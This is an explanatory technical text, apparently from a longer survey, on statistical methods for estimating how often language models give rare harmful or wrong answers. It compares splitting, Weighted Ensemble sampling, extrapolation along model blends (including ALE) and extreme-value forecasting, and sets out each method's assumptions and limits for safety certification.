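The direct counts are a weak check on probabilities that low. In 10,000 answers, a failure with a chance of one in 10,000 occurs once on average and has a 37% chance of not occurring at all. The comparison left out requests with a direct count of zero, so for requests with this failure probability, the remaining counts would be about 58% too high on average. Some of the estimates are far too low for direct sampling to confirm. The estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one hostile question about gender was five in a trillion, compared with 1.5 in 1,000 for the most harmful of 25 rewordings.

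A precise estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of the failure rate across real queries, which also depends on how people phrase their questions. Angell and colleagues chose requests reasonably likely to cause failures and left ordinary traffic for future work. Their method requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors often lack. Any errors by the automatic judge also carry over into the estimates.

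### Iterative Unalignment

Angell and colleagues needed examples of the failure to build and tune their proposal. For very rare failures, collecting those examples can be as hard as the original problem. Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, does not start from examples. It trains the altered version to favor something that tends to accompany the failure, and penalizes it for moving too far from the original model. Without the penalty, training could settle on a few easy ways of producing the failure and make the others even rarer, giving those others enormous weights.

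The researchers tested the method on 319 events and two models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most events were the appearance of a chosen token in a short text. The others required three tokens to appear together or a simple classifier to rate the text as profane. None was a realistic safety failure, but the researchers could check the true probability of most of them. For a single token, they added up the probability that the model gave it at each step, which gives an accurate figure even if the token never appears. This let them test events as rare as one in a billion.

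The method did best on the rarest events. For single tokens with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, it cut the total computing needed on GPT-2 Small, including training, by a factor of more than 800. However, the accuracy standard was loose. In the main comparisons, 95% of repeated estimates had to be within a factor of ten of the truth, so if the true rate were one in 10,000, any estimate from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 would be close enough.

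Near one in 10,000, training cost more than it saved. The next table shows four of the three-token events on GPT-2 Small.

| Tokens that must appear | Probability | Direct samples | Weighted samples | Total computing, relative to direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "people", in order | 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 2.4 times |
| "the", "was", "village", in any order | 1 in 12,400 | 37,162 | 640 | 1.8 times |
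| "a", "the", "king", in order | 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 0.7 times |
| "the", "was", "connect", in order | 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 0.03 times |

Direct sampling needs about 3 divided by the event's probability in samples. An estimate of zero counts as infinitely wrong, so there must be enough samples to give a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. The zero-failure test is based on the same requirement.

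Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size to adjust the penalty during training, but they acknowledge that observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". If the altered version misses one way the event can happen, the weights in a batch can look steady because events of that kind never appear. Yang and colleagues could detect such errors in their tests because they had reference probabilities, which auditors of a real failure would lack.

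Importance sampling would also save less work if people had to judge the results. For each single-token event, the method checked all 38,400 texts generated for training. Searching them for a word takes a program little computation. But clinicians checking for a wrong dose would have to grade 38,400 answers for training alone, more than the 29,956 needed to certify a failure rate below one in 10,000.

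## Estimating rare failures by splitting and extrapolation

Importance sampling works only if the proposal distribution produces the right failures. Splitting needs no proposal distribution because it samples from the original model and approaches a failure in stages. Extrapolation measures failures under conditions that make them common, then projects the trend back to ordinary use. Both methods can estimate a failure rate near one in 10,000 from about a thousand graded samples, but only by assuming something about how failures arise.

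### How splitting works

Splitting estimates a rare probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities, one for each intermediate stage. Suppose a model can reach a failure F only by passing through stages 1, 2 and 3. Then

P(F) = P(1) · P(2 given 1) · P(3 given 2) · P(F given 3).

The tester chooses a measure of how close a sample is to failure, and a threshold for each stage. The share of an initial batch that reaches stage 1 estimates P(1). The tester discards the other samples, copies the survivors until the batch is back to full size, and lets each copy continue at random. The share of copies that reach stage 2 estimates the next probability, and the tester repeats the process until some copies fail. The product of the shares estimates the failure rate.

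Take four steps, each with a probability of 0.1, and 250 samples per step. About 25 samples survive each of the first three steps, and the tester makes about ten copies of each. The product is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If the copies behave like independent samples, the relative variances of the four shares add up, and the relative error of the estimate is about

√(4 · 0.9/(0.1 · 250)) = √0.144 ≈ 38%.

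That takes 1,000 samples in total. A direct sample of 1,000 would contain 0.1 failures on average, and none 90% of the time. Direct sampling would need about 69,000 samples to match the 38% error.

Real runs do worse than this ideal because copies of the same survivor share a history. If only three of the 25 survivors are heading toward failure, their copies provide little more than three independent pieces of evidence about what happens next.

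Splitting also requires partial answers to show signs of a coming failure. A story may turn nasty over several sentences, but a drug dose can be wrong because of a single digit. Until the model writes that digit, the bad answer may look exactly like a good one, so the tester can't tell which partial answers to copy. The last step then still has a one-in-10,000 chance of failure, and splitting is no better than direct sampling.

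Failures that bypass the stages are more dangerous because they make the estimate wrong without making it look uncertain. Suppose half of all failures develop through the stages and half occur in answers that had seemed ordinary. The tester discards ordinary-looking answers early, so the estimate is about one in 20,000, half the true rate, and its apparent error is much the same as before.

If 250 samples reach the last step and none fails, the rule of three limits the last probability to 1.2%. Multiplying by 0.1³ gives an overall limit of about one in 80,000, ignoring the sampling error in the earlier steps. A direct sample of 1,000 with no failures would give a much higher limit, 3 in 1,000. As before, the lower limit is valid only if every failure has to pass through the stages, which cannot be checked from the run.

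### Weighted Ensemble sampling

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of splitting that doesn't rule out sudden failures. Huber and Kim introduced this method in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other.

The model starts N answers to the same prompt, each with a weight of 1/N. At set checkpoints, a program pauses the answers and sorts them into bins by how likely they seem to end in failure. It copies answers in sparse bins and drops some from crowded ones until every occupied bin holds about the same number. It then divides each bin's total weight equally among the bin's new members. The original model continues each answer from there. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the answers that fail.

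Suppose 98 of 100 partial answers look ordinary and two look suspicious. After copying, there are 50 of each. Each ordinary answer has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and each suspicious one has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If five suspicious answers and no ordinary ones end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

Copying never changes a bin's total weight, so the estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins. An answer that looks ordinary until it suddenly fails is still counted, with a large weight. Badly chosen bins do make single runs less accurate.

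Liu and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories. In one test, the model continued a story about a girl who finds a huge cabinet, and an automatic classifier scored the result for toxicity. About a million direct samples produced only 13 toxic stories, a reference rate of 1.24 per 100,000. Each Weighted Ensemble run used 14,336 samples. Direct sampling with that many would find 0.18 toxic stories on average.

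| How the program sorted partial stories | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Runs with an estimate of zero | Direct samples that one sample is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model's internal values, then by toxicity | 1.29 | 3% | 2.16 |
| By toxicity throughout | 1.86 | 6% | 0.38 |
| At random | 2.14 | 91% | 0.18 |

The toxicity score helps little early in a story, because a story that will turn toxic may still seem harmless. The values the model computes as it writes can contain earlier signs of where the text is heading. But the benefit depends on which values the program uses. With another choice, each sample was worth only 1.01 direct samples, and auditors would not know in advance which choice was best.

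A single run in the top row is also less reliable than the average suggests. The estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 per 100,000, which is larger than the rate itself. The main improvement over direct sampling was that few runs returned zero, whereas about 84% of direct samples of that size would.

Liu and colleagues also tested a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, on requests for harmful help, using 1,024 samples per run. For three kinds of request with failure rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, the average estimates were within 26% of the reference rates and were closer than those from Angell and colleagues' importance sampling method. These failures are at least 25 times as common as a failure that occurs once in 10,000 samples. For the two more common kinds, the estimates varied at least as much as estimates from direct sampling would with the same budget.

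Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when auditors broaden their definition of failure after the run. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 29 per 100,000. When they reused the original samples, two methods with proposals built for the old definition underestimated the new rate by about 60%. The Weighted Ensemble estimates were off by 1% to 14%, because the original model had written all the stories, without a proposal steering it away from those that the new definition added.

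### Splitting on a model's internal values

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem, in which a tiny model very rarely chooses a particular next token. Closeness to this event is easy to measure because the model gives every token a score. The measure is the target token's score minus the highest score among the other tokens, and the model chooses the target when this margin is above zero.

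Searching for inputs that raise the margin is difficult, so Parulekar and Liu worked with the internal values from which the model calculates its final scores. They fitted a simple distribution to those values and drew samples from it. They then raised the threshold in steps. At each step, they discarded the samples below the threshold and copied the rest. They shifted each copy at random so that the copies didn't stay identical, and rejected any shift that took a copy back below the threshold.

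They tried this on Wu and Hilton's three model sizes, using 256 target tokens for each input distribution. The splitting estimates were centered closer to the true values than those of the other methods. But they varied more from token to token than estimates from one of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods. That method's estimates tended to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

When Parulekar and Liu gave equal penalties to overestimates and underestimates by the same factor, splitting had lower error than extrapolation at all three model sizes. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, extrapolation did better. An auditor certifying a model has reason to prefer overestimates, since an underestimate could lead them to approve a model that misses its target.

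Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to a mismatch between the fitted distribution and the tail of the real internal values. Running the procedure longer would not correct these underestimates, because the procedure explores the fitted distribution instead of the real one.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Developers often have a less safe version of a model in which the failure is common. Pernice and Aranguri use such a version in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), where a rollout is one sampled answer. They blend the token scores of the two models at every step of an answer:

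blended score = α · original model's score + (1 − α) · less safe model's score.

The blend is the less safe model at α = 0 and the original model at α = 1. As α increases, the logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly linearly. Pernice and Aranguri measure the rate where failures are common, fit a line to its logarithm, and extend the line to α = 1.

Suppose the blended model fails on 10% of answers at α = 0.4 and 1% at α = 0.6. Each increase of 0.2 divides the rate by ten, so the line reaches 1 in 10,000 at α = 1. Extrapolating this far magnifies small measurement errors. If the second measurement had been 1.5% instead of 1%, the line would have reached 3.4 in 10,000.

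Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and on a copy from which they had removed the internal direction responsible for refusals. They took harmful requests that the original had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to distinguish the requests it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would always refuse. Their method matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers. However, the test measured how well the method ranked the requests, and a method can rank requests correctly even if every failure rate it estimates is wrong by a factor of ten.

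The fitting rule can also bias the estimate. It stops at the first blend with no compliant answers and uses only the points before it. A point with an expected count of one therefore enters the fit only if it has at least one compliant answer, and its measured rate is then 58% too high on average. This tends to flatten the line and raise the estimate. Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight-line relationship is an observation and may not hold elsewhere.

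### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Reichherzer and colleagues also extrapolate along a path between models. Their method, ALE, uses the versions of a model from before and after a round of training meant to suppress the failure, so it doesn't need a model that someone has deliberately made less safe. In their notation, α = −1 is the trained model and α = 0 is the earlier one. Increasing α from −1 to 0 undoes the training, and increasing it past 0 moves the model further in the same direction, which makes failures common enough to count.

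The line becomes useless where the failure rate levels off near 100%. ALE therefore looks for a straight stretch before that point by measuring how far the amplified model's word probabilities have moved from the earlier model's. This search requires no graded answers. ALE then grades one batch of about 1,000 answers at the chosen point, α*.

The batch gives both the height and the slope of the line. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all possible failing answers. For each failure in the batch, software can calculate how fast the logarithm of that answer's probability changes with α. The average over the failures, s, estimates the slope of the log failure rate, and the forecast for another point β is

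estimated rate at β = measured rate at α* · e^(s · (β − α*)).

In the example of code that compares secret tokens, the chosen point was α* = 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 answers failed. The line had to extend back from there by 4.5 steps to reach the earlier model and 5.5 steps to reach the trained one.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE's estimates of 41 failure rates with direct counts. Each rate was for one version of a model on one task, and the rates ranged from a few failures per 100,000 answers to a few per hundred. The estimates were within a factor of three for 37 of the 41. Each graded batch had 1,024 answers and could be used to estimate more than one rate, but ALE also needed an ungraded scan, which was usually larger than the batch. On 32 rates, ALE's typical error was a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for a line fitted to four smaller batches with the same total number of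 graded answers.

ALE assumes that the trend stays straight all the way from the graded batch to the target. The misses show several ways this can go wrong:

- On a task that converted files from one format to another, the estimate was about eight times too low. Direct sampling of the trained model had found eight failures in 100,000 answers, and only one of the eight programs also appeared among the amplified failures. The common failures were therefore a poor guide to the rare ones.
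- On an encryption task, the estimate for the earlier model was five times too high, even though the amplified failures included most of the programs found by direct sampling.
- On a task involving web addresses, 698 of the 1,024 amplified answers failed, so the batch was already too close to saturation. The line would have overestimated the two target rates by factors of about 11 and 71. ALE now declines to give an estimate when more than half the batch fails, so these targets are not among the 41. But Reichherzer and colleagues added that rule after collecting the direct samples for this task.

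The estimates depend heavily on the choice of α*. In a separate check on 35 targets, moving the batch one step further from the target models left only six estimates within a factor of three.

A self-training loop provides the pair of models that ALE needs, since the developer has copies of the model from before and after each round. If a round made some failure more common, the developer could push the change further in the same direction instead of reversing it, as Reichherzer and colleagues did with three models they had trained toward failure. The developer would still have to suspect that the model fails on drug-dose questions and have a way to grade the answers. The evidence so far covers one base model, Qwen3-8B, on fixed prompts that ask for short pieces of code.

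### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

All the model-blending tests estimated how often a model fails on a given prompt. Jones and colleagues instead forecast how bad the worst query will be when a model receives far more queries than anyone tested. They start from each tested query's elicitation probability q, which is its chance of producing the failure. This probability can be informative even when the model's first answer was acceptable.

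Let Q(n) be the level of q that only one query in n reaches. A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough estimate of Q(1,000), but Q(100,000) requires extrapolation. Jones and colleagues convert each q into a score that rises with it:

ψ = −log(−log q).

For the highest scores, they assume that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line:

log(share of queries with a score above ψ) = a · ψ + b,

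where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for the score gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

and converting back to a probability gives

Q(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log Q(n) by a constant factor less than one. The next table shows an invented example with a factor of two-thirds. The first two rows are test results, and the others are forecasts.

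| Number of queries, n | Level that one query in n reaches, Q(n) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three families of distributions. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the upper tail is almost exactly a straight line. Jones and colleagues chose this family by analogy with the regular improvement of language models during training, but they do not prove that elicitation probabilities must follow it.

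Jones and colleagues' main test covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote up to 100,000 queries about each one. To avoid sampling and grading responses, they mostly calculated the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

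Across all settings of the worst-query test, 72% were that close. The method's average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), compared with about 250 (2.4 powers of ten) for a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all queries. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Concentrating on the ten riskiest queries therefore helped considerably, though a tenfold error would be large for a certification target.

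Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers per query and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only about a factor of 1.5. But testing 1,000 queries this way takes at least 100,000 answers, and if people had to grade them at three minutes each, that would take at least 5,000 hours. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping queries early if they are unlikely to be among the riskiest.

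The ten highest scores may also miss the kind of query that causes failures. Suppose the assistant in the running example fails one time in ten on every dose question. A random sample of 300 queries has a 26% chance of including a dose question, and grading 100 answers to that question would almost certainly reveal the problem. Grading only one answer per query would have a 3% chance of catching a failure. But grading 100 answers to each of the 300 queries takes 30,000 gradings, and using those to grade one answer to each of 30,000 random queries would have a 95% chance of catching a failure.

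In the other 74% of samples, none of the ten riskiest queries is about doses. A line fitted to those ten gives no information about dose questions, so it could fit them well and still miss the damage entirely. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the tail. They also tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and always kept the mix of queries the same.

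### What each method requires

Every method requires someone to specify the failure in advance, and most also require a program that can recognize it many thousands of times. The methods differ in the access they require and the assumptions they rely on.

| Method | Access required | Second model | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble | Ability to pause and copy partial answers; internal values for the best results | No | Partial answers show some sign of the coming failure |
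| Parulekar and Liu's splitting | Internal values | No | The fitted distribution has the right tail |
| Logit-path extrapolation | All token scores from both models | Yes, one that fails often | The log failure rate follows a straight line |
| ALE | All token probabilities from both models | Yes, an earlier version | The same, starting from one graded batch |
| Extreme-value forecasting | Token probabilities, or many answers per query | No | The riskiest queries in the test reveal the shape of the tail |

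An outside auditor who can only send questions to a model and read its answers can make extreme-value forecasts only by repeated sampling. Weighted Ensemble could also work without internal values if the service lets the auditor continue partial answers, but it may be less accurate, as it was in the story test. The company that trained the model has every kind of access listed in the table, but it still has to decide which failures to look for, and a wrong dose is much harder for a program to recognize than an unsafe line of code.

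### Why an extrapolated estimate is not a confidence bound

The zero-failure bound holds for any failure rate and any pattern of failures, provided the sample is random and the grading is sound. An extrapolated estimate also has error from the gap between the real trend and the straight line, and more samples do not reduce that error.

Reichherzer and colleagues separate the two kinds of error. If the estimate has to cover a distance Δ, and the slope of the log failure rate never changes faster than C per unit of α, then the error in the log failure rate is at most

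(error in the measured rate) + Δ · (error in the slope) + C · Δ²/2,

where the first error is also on a logarithmic scale. Grading more answers reduces the first two terms. The last depends on how much the trend bends between the batch and the target, where nobody has counted failures. Over the 5.5 steps in the token-comparison example, a C of 0.1 would allow the estimate to be wrong by a factor of 4.5 even with perfect measurements, and a C of 0.2 by a factor of about 21. Reichherzer and colleagues can estimate the bend at the batch itself, but not the largest bend along the whole path. Their plotted error bands leave curvature out.

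A good record on past targets does not guarantee that the next estimate will be accurate either. A valid 95% upper bound falls below the true value at most 5% of the time, while the extreme-value forecasts did so 34% of the time. ALE missed by more than a factor of three on four of 41 targets. Even if the 41 targets were independent draws from the same population as the next one, the true rate of such misses could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. They are not independent, because many share a model or a graded batch. Reichherzer and colleagues also had to choose targets with at least five failures in direct sampling, so their record does not cover failures too rare to count, where a developer would most want an estimate.

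An estimate can still help a developer decide whether a certification test is worth running. Suppose ALE estimates a model's failure rate at one in 100,000 and the target is one in 10,000. Certifying the model still takes 29,956 answers without a failure. If the estimate is right, the model has a 74% chance of passing. If the true rate is three times the estimate, the chance falls to 41%, and the developer may prefer a longer test that allows a few failures.
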